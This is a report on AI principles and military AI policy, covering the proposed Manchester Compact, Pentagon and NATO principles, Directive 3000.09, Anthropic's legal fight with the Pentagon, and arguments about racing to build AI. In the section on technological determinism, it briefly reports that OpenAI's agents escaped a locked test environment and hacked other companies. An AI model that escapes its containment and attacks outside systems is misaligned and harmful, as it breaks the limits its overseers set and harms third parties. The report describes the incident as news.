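The British government is now proposing a new set of international principles. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 next year to seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
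- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors".

All four concern how to build and supervise AI. The last comes closest to addressing purpose, but it favours good uses without ruling out any system. This is surprising because Burnham's accompanying warning described AI that improves itself without human direction, in ways people might not be able to understand or control, as a "dangerous tipping point". If humans must always keep control and nobody knows how to control such a system, the principle implies that nobody should build it yet. The Prime Minister's Office does not draw that conclusion, although legislators elsewhere have proposed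 banning superintelligence.

The Compact is still only a proposal, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. Those standards could include a stopping rule. A lack of authority can't explain why there is none so far, because a government can propose a ban to its own parliament and to other governments. Burnham himself chose the mandate of his new Cabinet committee on AI, which is to unlock the technology's opportunities as well as manage it safely.

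### Whether the task or the power matters

This evidence counts against the claim about power. UNESCO and the American science office could not stop a project, yet both wrote about refusing AI. Agencies under Executive Order 13960 could stop their own projects, but the recorded outcome is the retirement of systems that fail to comply. Power matters more for the form a refusal takes, since only legislators could turn one into a ban with fines.

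The claim about the task fits better. The OECD asked for principles that would foster adoption and received them, while bodies concerned with rights or ethics produced a justification test, a list of exclusions and a duty to consider bans. The EU expert group's change of position on social scoring between its two documents also supports this claim. Timing seems a weaker explanation. The OECD wrote first and public worry about AI grew afterwards, but the OECD revised its text in 2024, when its drafters could read both UNESCO's test and the Blueprint. Its changes covered subjects from misinformation to environmental sustainability, and the one closest to refusing a system was the clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems.

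Drafters asked to promote AI are less likely to include refusal, but they can include it if someone also wants them to protect people. China's norms came out of a programme to promote AI and still include an instruction for researchers to refrain from unethical work. The AI Act lists support for innovation among its subjects and also contains ten bans.

The mandate is also hard to treat as a cause because governments write the mandates of the bodies they set up, and many governments belong to several of these organisations. Germany, France and Japan belonged to both the OECD and UNESCO, and accepted a text on adoption from the OECD and a test of whether to use AI from UNESCO. They could have asked the OECD's experts which systems nobody should build, but they asked about trust and adoption instead. They may have done so out of commercial interest, or because they believed AI was coming anyway.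 If so, those interests or beliefs shaped the text through the mandate.

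## Military principles and weapons review

The two best-known military sets of AI principles, which the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and NATO in 2021, don't include the option of not building a system. Armed forces often reject weapons because they cost too much, don't work or would be illegal, so they should find it easier than most issuers to include that option. The department does have a procedure for refusing an autonomous weapon before full development, but it is in a separate directive, first issued more than seven years before the principles.

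### The American and NATO principles

In 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for designing, developing and deploying AI, in combat and elsewhere. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, chaired the board. The leaders assumed that the Pentagon would have AI, so under the mandate explanation we would expect principles about how to build it. The board reported in October 2019, and the Secretary of Defense adopted an edited version on 21 February 2020. NATO's defence ministers agreed six similar principles in October 2021. The American column below follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which restates the five American principles in full.

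| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No principle | Lawfulness: follow national and international law |
| Responsibility | Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | Responsibility and accountability: the same, with clear human responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable: take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation: the same, including in data sets |
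| Understanding | Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design | Explainability and traceability: similar, with ways to verify and validate systems |
| Reliability | Reliable: give AI well-defined uses, and test it for those uses throughout its life | Reliability: the same, with certification procedures |
| Control | Governable: detect and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to switch off deployed systems that misbehave | Governability: the same, with appropriate human-machine interaction |

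Neither the Pentagon's nor NATO's AI principles specify which weapons are lawful. The Pentagon's principles don't include one on lawfulness because its staff must already obey the law of war, and NATO's lawfulness principle refers to existing law without adding to it.

The word "unintended" appears three times in the five American principles. The principles are designed to catch AI that does something its owners did not want, such as a drone that attacks an ambulance by mistake. If a commander orders the drone to attack the ambulance, the drone is working as intended and the commander is breaking the law of war. The principles give staff little help in judging a plan that is legal and works as intended but is still a bad idea.

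The Pentagon also softened the board's wording slightly. The board had recommended avoiding unintended bias, and the Pentagon changed this to minimising it. The board had also mentioned "escalatory" behaviour as a reason to switch a system off, but the adopted text refers only to unintended behaviour.

Both sets of principles are at level 1 on the four-level scale. They don't rule out any specific use, and they provide for switching off a deployed system but not for dropping a planned one. Leaving the law to other documents is reasonable, but only if those documents address whether the weapon should be built.

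### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it starts at an earlier stage than almost any AI principles document.

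A reviewer starts from the weapon's normal, expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused. The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons. If none does, general rules apply. A weapon is illegal if it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The protocol also forbids weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

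For an autonomous weapon, the rule about aiming is the hardest to apply, because compliance depends on how the software behaves in places where nobody has tested it. A review can also approve a weapon for some settings and not others. A reviewer might find a drone lawful over open sea but unlawful over a city, and the state could then buy it with a restriction on its use.

Article 36 does not specify who must carry out the review. The reviewers are usually lawyers who work for the same armed forces or ministry that wants the weapon. States don't have to publish their findings, and most publish little or nothing about their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often a review ends in refusal.

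The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its armed forces carry out legal reviews under the Pentagon's own directives.

Weapons reviews are a real check, but they assess whether a weapon is legal, not whether it should exist. A lawyer can't reject a legal weapon because it would waste money, start an arms race or be easy for terrorists to copy. Nor can a lawyer reject it out of a belief that no machine should choose whom to kill, unless that belief is also a rule of law.

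Reviews also have to keep up with software. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) calls it a "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. An update can change how a weapon recognises its targets, so a weapon that passed review may work differently a few months later.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has an additional check on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless such a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is made available for operational use.

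Three officials must approve the weapon before development and three before fielding, and any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. If they don't approve, the outcome in the directive's flowchart is "Do not develop or field the system."

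The directive reaches level 3 because it requires a go/no-go decision in which named officials review the system at two set points and may stop it. However, it is an internal order rather than a statement of principles. If the city had copied the procedure for its fraud score, three named officials would have had to approve the software before full development and again before it delayed anyone's rent.

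Before development, the officials must verify seven things:

- Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
- The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise stops or asks for more instructions.
- Its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets.
- Its design minimises the probability and consequences of failure.
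- Plans exist to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it.
- If it contains AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the five principles and the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Most of these plans must be carried out before the weapon is fielded. The officials look for test evidence, trained operators, clear controls for switching the weapon off, the ability to reprogram it quickly, and a completed legal review.

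The criteria are demanding, but nearly all of them concern how to build the weapon well. None covers whether a simpler weapon would do, or whether rivals would copy this one. Other Pentagon procedures assess military need, so someone may consider alternatives there, but the senior review doesn't require it. A team that fails the review can usually improve the design and apply again. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets".

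The first decision also comes later than one might expect, because formal development starts at "Milestone B", a set point in the Pentagon's purchasing process, for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. By then the developers have a design and supporters with a reason to defend it.

### Which weapons are exempt

Some invented weapons show where the directive requires senior review.

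| Invented weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Software that ranks suspected targets for an officer, who chooses which to attack | No | Semi-autonomous, because a person selects the targets |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | The drone selects its own targets |
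| The same drone, altered to look for soldiers | Yes, again | The new targets differ substantially from the approved ones |
| A program that chooses enemy computer networks and attacks them | No | The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons |

The exemptions from senior review cover autonomous weapons only for attacks on objects, so every autonomous weapon that would select people as targets needs that review. This rule is stricter than anything in the AI principles. The only exception is that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests a waiver.

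The exemption for the target-ranking software is more worrying, because an officer who has ten seconds to accept or reject each suggestion may accept most of them. The exemption depends on who makes the choice, however little thought that person can give it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours updating the definitions to treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring some of the software under senior review.

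The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its decisions, and no refusal appears to be on the public record. There may have been none, or the refusals may be secret. Weak proposals may also be dropped before they reach the three officials, which would suggest that the procedure works. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply. The directive also does not rule out any kind of weapon in advance. When it was revised in 2023, Breaking Defense quoted an assurance that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

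On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 version of the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The deadline passed at the start of September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 one still seems to be current.

The update could go in either direction. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary in June about the risks of a rapid revision, especially one that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions without a complete rewrite, because people use "autonomous weapons" and related terms to mean different things.

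### The strategy of January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, in a memorandum signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", described military AI as a race, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In a section on "Responsible AI", Hegseth calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and wants models free of suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He therefore gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

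A supplier that signs the clause can't prohibit uses that the law allows. The Pentagon alone then decides about those uses, under rules that its own officials mostly write.

The memorandum also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants to eliminate "blockers". The senior review of autonomous weapons comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive it. The memorandum does not mention the directive, and nothing public shows that the board has done so. The directive already allows the review to be waived, but only for urgent military need, and the memorandum sets no such condition for the board.

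The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up the board, which is meant to remove obstacles. The same official is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and that requirement is itself an obstacle.

The memorandum reverses the usual burden of proof. Military exercises that do not meaningfully include AI and autonomy will face a review of their funding, so a commander may need to justify leaving AI out. Under the memorandum's one provision for abandoning AI tools, officials are to decide which tools to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how much they help the mission. This could end useless projects quickly, but a dangerous tool would pass if it were popular and effective.

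### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

The five principles formally remain in effect. Hegseth neither named nor rescinded them in January, and Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapons to follow them, is still in force. An official who approved a weapon without checking its consistency with the principles would be violating the directive.

The principles' practical effect is less certain. Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum, so the older text should give way where the two conflict. They don't conflict on every point, since a commander who wants speed still needs a weapon that hits the right target, and the principles on reliability and control help with that. The principle on bias may be more vulnerable, because an official could treat work on unintended bias as the ideological tuning that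 Hegseth rejected.

The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply its AI principles. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that government auditors found nearly half of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI unfinished and its AI oversight office 70% understaffed.

### Anthropic's two refusals

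The dispute over "any lawful use" became public because of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

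Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance for different reasons. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. A better model might remove the first objection but not the second.

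The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He said an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation. Michael argued that the military would be relying on a "black box" from a hostile company that could disable or alter it during a war.

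*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, puts the case more moderately. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Amodei, and another chief executive might refuse uses that most people support.

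On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

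### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
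| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, without a fair process | Weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility |

Lin found that the evidence of a security risk was thin. Anthropic could not monitor, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so its limits existed only in the contract. The government had largely dropped its claim of a backdoor and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible deal, writing "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting sabotage. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she stressed that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI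 vendor of its choice".

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

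The two rulings can therefore coexist. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's decision bars the designation under Section 3252 and the wider ban on contractors' business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

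The government's argument about accountability is a good reason to buy AI from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes, say, army boots from using Claude in its accounts department.

### What the refusal cost and what it stopped

The dispute is better evidence about excluded uses than Google's list. Google wrote that list after deciding to leave Project Maven and deleted it when the political climate changed. Anthropic kept its two exclusions when a large customer threatened the company and demanded their removal. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Commercial incentives alone don't easily explain keeping the exclusions, although the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since, and other customers may value a reputation for keeping promises.

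Anthropic's refusal does not show that excluding a use stops a weapon from being built. The company had already built Claude and sold it to the military, so it was only limiting how the model could be used. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one of them supplies the same capability, the system will still be built, but by a different company.

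The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars AI companies from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns. A company that accepts "any lawful use" would then have to make its real decision before signing, when it knows least about what the military will do with the model.

### Talks on banning autonomous weapons

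States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. These talks are the most direct negotiation between governments over whether a whole class of AI weapon may exist. Many states want to ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest, while others think existing law is enough. The talks require consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

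The parties asked their group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American legislators, reported that states still hadn't agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. No treaty in force deals specifically with these weapons. The UN General Assembly has also held consultations in New York. It can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it can't bind the states that vote against it.

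The convention's parties have banned a new type of weapon before. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which were not yet common. The protocol prohibits using or transferring these lasers but does not expressly forbid states from developing them.

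## The assumption that AI will be built, and the case for leaving the question out

When Anthropic refused two military uses of its model, Hegseth replied that he had many other vendors. People who draft AI principles may reason the same way about AI as a whole: someone is going to build it, so there is little point in asking whether anyone should. Unlike drafting by committee or a commercial motive, this explanation for the omission is also an argument, and it can be sound or unsound. It has three premises:

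1. AI is coming, whatever any person or organisation decides.
2. Ethics therefore can't change whether AI exists, only how good or bad it is.
3. Designers determine how good or bad a system is, so ethics is mainly a job for people with design expertise.

Anyone who accepts all three will write principles for designers and leave out the question of whether to build.

### Whether AI is coming anyway

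The first premise is a form of technological determinism, which *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) defines as the theory that technology develops by its own logic of efficiency and acts on society from outside, so society has to adapt. Greene and colleagues found determinism in the seven statements they studied, and American senators have expressed it too.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach argues that senators took up such ideas from industry, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings before Dally. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and predicted that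 a pause in development, which some experts had requested, would not happen. Whether it happened depended partly on people in his position, because a chairman who doesn't propose a pause because he expects none makes a pause less likely.

Leach also points to a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who described AI as inevitable yet warned that strict rules would stifle it. A witness could reconcile the two claims by saying that AI will be built somewhere, but any one country can lose its lead. The witness would then be conceding that a country's decisions affect what its companies build.

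The first premise, that AI will be built, is plausible for AI as a field but false for most particular systems. Researchers in many countries know how to train models, and no single government could now erase that knowledge. That doesn't mean a given city will use AI to score its benefit applicants for fraud. People have cancelled many planned power stations, even though nobody could have stopped the spread of electricity.

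The belief that AI will be built is common even among people who agree on little else. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds it in essays by the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds it among those who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, those who want to accelerate it and some critics who consider reform futile. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society are mostly about how technology changes history, and only partly about the technology itself. AI's progress since then has weakened the sceptics' case about what AI can do, but that doesn't make building it inevitable.

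By July 2026 many people inside the leading companies no longer treated the pace of AI as fixed. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Pausing is not the same as deciding not to build, and the employees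 asked only for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but they evidently think that decisions about AI's pace can make a difference.

### Whether ethics is a matter of design

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if AI in general is certain to be built, people still choose which systems to build, when and for whom, and they can make those choices well or badly.

In 2022 Hagendorff, who had earlier surveyed AI guidelines, criticised the whole field of AI ethics for treating AI as inevitable. He argued that researchers mostly focus on implementing AI appropriately and on value-sensitive design, which means building values such as privacy into a product. In his view, they seldom ask whether AI should be used for a given task, and draw red lines only in obvious cases such as autonomous weapons. His best example is explainability. Those who demand that AI explain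 its decisions in courts or lending imply that it may legitimately be used there once it can. Hagendorff would start from the goal of a peaceful, sustainable and just society, and then ask where AI belongs in it. He did not count how often researchers ask whether AI should be used, and there were exceptions, including Baumer and Silberman.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), another, earlier exception, calls this problem the "solutionism trap", which is the failure to see that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Researchers on fairness typically start with a model and check its data for bias, and the more careful ones go on to study the officials who will use it. Selbst and colleagues write that when researchers work outwards from a model like this, "there is never an opportunity to evaluate whether the technology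 should be built".

Selbst and colleagues identify two situations in which careful modelling will not help. In one, people disagree about what is fair or keep changing their minds, while software has to use one fixed definition. In the other, the setting is too complex to model. For example, a tool that predicts whether defendants will miss a court date may partly be measuring poverty, and its makers would need to understand how police, prosecutors and judges affect the records it learns from. The researchers recommend "heavy resistance" to introducing a system that depends on things nobody can measure.

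Design expertise is also not enough to make a system fair, because other people decide what to do with its output. Selbst and colleagues point out that a guarantee of equal treatment can fail if a judge follows only some of a tool's recommendations. Suppose the city's fraud software wrongly flags 490 honest applicants on each side of the river, and equal numbers of honest people applied from each side. If investigators clear the northern cases in a week and the southern ones in two months, the delays are unfair, and improving the model won't fix them. Narayanan (2025) likewise argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

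Questioning whether to build AI can go too far and become a rejection of all technical work. Abebe and colleagues wrote partly in reply to scholars who doubt that computing has any value for social problems, and argued that technical work can be part of a wider reform. The city's alternatives support this argument, since matching declared incomes against payroll records also takes software, though not software that predicts who is dishonest.

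### If we do not build it, others will

A company can reject determinism and still build a system it has doubts about, because it expects a rival to build one. Politicians sometimes use a similar argument to defend selling weapons to an oppressive regime, saying that the victims will be no worse off than without the sale. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument" and contends that it often fails to justify the sale. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, considers the related problem that a job one person turns down may go to the next applicant.

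The argument depends on how likely a rival is to build the system and how harmful the rival's version would be. Suppose a company's product would do 100 units of harm, and a rival is 80% likely to build one if the company refuses. If the rival's product would be equally harmful, refusing cuts the expected harm to 80. If the rival is careless and its product would do 130 units, refusing raises the expected harm to 104. Refusing changes nothing only if a rival is certain to build the same thing just as soon. The company that wants to build the product usually makes both estimates itself, which is a reason to distrust them.

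The argument is strongest when many suppliers sell much the same product, as Hegseth thought they did. It fails for a system built for one client. A vendor that declines to build the fraud score may lose the contract to another vendor, but a city that turns the score down can't use that excuse, because no other city will score its residents.

It also fails when nobody can quickly replace the supplier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China because he says China is several years behind the United States in producing them in quantity, and those years may be critical. Yet he also argues that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor. The two positions are consistent if China can replace an American AI model more easily than the chips.

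Agreements are a harder case, because each party has to expect the others to keep them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two developers, where higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
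|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This developer builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build, although both would be better off if neither did. In the trust dilemma, each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 12.5%.

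The two games differ only in whether a developer would rather build alone than have nobody build. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that even the winner of a race should prefer that nobody had raced, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This is persuasive for a government that believes in the danger, but one that doubts it will still see a prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning also doesn't extend to most AI products, such as nudification apps, because their makers are not among the victims. When the harm falls on other people, restraint will usually require a law.

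Trust is also hard to create. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) recommends building trust between companies, and quotes OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The quoted promise doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could make such promises credible, such as by writing limits into its AI models' instructions. It also notes that current training methods sometimes fail to make models behave as intended.

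People who use the competition argument tend to treat their rivals' plans as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, argues similarly that once one company builds an ethically dubious model, others are at a disadvantage if they don't follow. The Stanford researchers also think it matters morally who builds a bad system, even when someone else would have built it. They conclude that deciding when not to build is a task for the profession as well as for individuals.

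### The best case for leaving the question out

A drafter who regards every AI system as optional can still have good reasons to leave out the question of whether to build it. Most principles address people who are already building something. An engineer halfway through a project needs to know how to test it, and advice about whether to start comes too late. But guidance for surgeons covers when not to operate, although all its readers have chosen to be surgeons. The Stanford report, which also addresses people who build AI, has a section headed "When not to build". Such advice is still useful to managers, who also read principles and will have other projects to approve.

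A second defence of leaving the question out is that legislatures, courts and buyers should decide what gets built. Voters can remove legislators, courts hear both sides, and buyers know what they need. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, cites the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who wants legislation to follow ethics quickly because law has democratic legitimacy and the state can enforce it. This is a strong reason not to let companies decide for everyone, but a company that declines to build a system leaves others free to build it.

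These institutions also tend to act late. The EU's bans apply when a supplier sells a system or someone uses it, and courts usually hear a case after someone has been harmed. If drafters leave the question to legislators, and legislators think as Blumenthal did, nobody asks it. The city can't pass the question on, because it both adopted the principles and is the buyer.

General-purpose models pose a more serious difficulty. A team that builds a fraud score knows what it is for, but a company that trains a foundation model can't foresee most of what its customers will do with it, so asking whether the model's purpose is legitimate won't get a useful answer. The Stanford researchers respond by also asking when a model should be built and by what criteria. They apply this question to both the foundation model and each version that a developer adapts for a task. An adapted version has a purpose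 that someone can examine. Even for the underlying model, a company can estimate the model's energy use before training starts and find out whether people agreed to the use of their data. This answers only part of the objection, because neither fact settles whether the model will do more good than harm.

Finally, not building a system has drawbacks. If the city's software works as well as in the invented example, random checks would miss 137 fraudsters whom it would have caught. The possible losses from not building AGI are far larger. At one of the hearings Leach studied, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated AGI's value at $14 quadrillion at least, though he did not explain the figure there. Such losses are a good reason to compare building a system with not building it, which requires asking whether to build it.

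The Stanford report describes refusing to build as a deliberate choice about what deserves people's time, money, expertise and energy, and explicitly denies that it means doing nothing. Better public policy or more funding, it notes, will sometimes address a problem better than a model. The American Blueprint recommends deploying a system only if it outperforms the existing procedure. The Stanford report goes further here, accepting that a community may keep its existing method even when a model performs better, because it values human contact or decisions that people can understand.

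The history of medical research ethics offers a partial defence of the omission. Van Maanen recounts how Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin served on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed on what to do in specific cases and disagreed about the moral reasoning behind their conclusions. If AI is similar, a general set of principles is a poor place to settle which systems people should build. But it could still require someone to ask whether each system should be built, and van Maanen favours an ethics based on questions instead of principles.

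### Whether principles matter enough to fix

Munn gives a more radical reason not to worry about the omission, arguing that AI principles are useless. He calls them meaningless, because their terms are vague; isolated, because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. He cites an experiment in which telling software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference. He also cites interviews at five companies, where every respondent admitted that their AI development did not take ethics into account. If Munn is right, asking whether to build a system would change as little as the existing principles do.

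He would put the effort into studying wider injustice and into auditing and accountability. Accountability might mean "halting an AI service altogether", but that applies only to services that already exist.

A published reply to Munn accuses him of cherry-picking. It describes one set of guidelines with more than 70 specific requirements, and argues that guidelines should not be blamed for weak enforcement, since they can lead to enforceable standards and laws. This is a good answer to the charge that all guidelines are vague. But the requirements it quotes, on staff responsibilities, trade-offs, bias and diversity, all concern how to build and run a system. Guidelines could become far more precise without addressing whether to build one.

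Munn was milder in an interview the following month (Hendrix, 2022, *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*). Asked whether a professional code of ethics was fruitless, he replied that it was "good as a starting point". He also described a series of Māori tests for judging whether a technology is valid and legitimate and whether it is "something that we want to have". He thought applying them to AI was perhaps speculative, but productive.

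## Frameworks that include a go/no-go decision

Asking whether people want a technology settles little unless someone must answer at a set time and can say no. A few frameworks try to set up such a decision. They are working documents, mostly longer and drier than statements of principle, and they differ most in their grounds for saying no.

### The American risk framework

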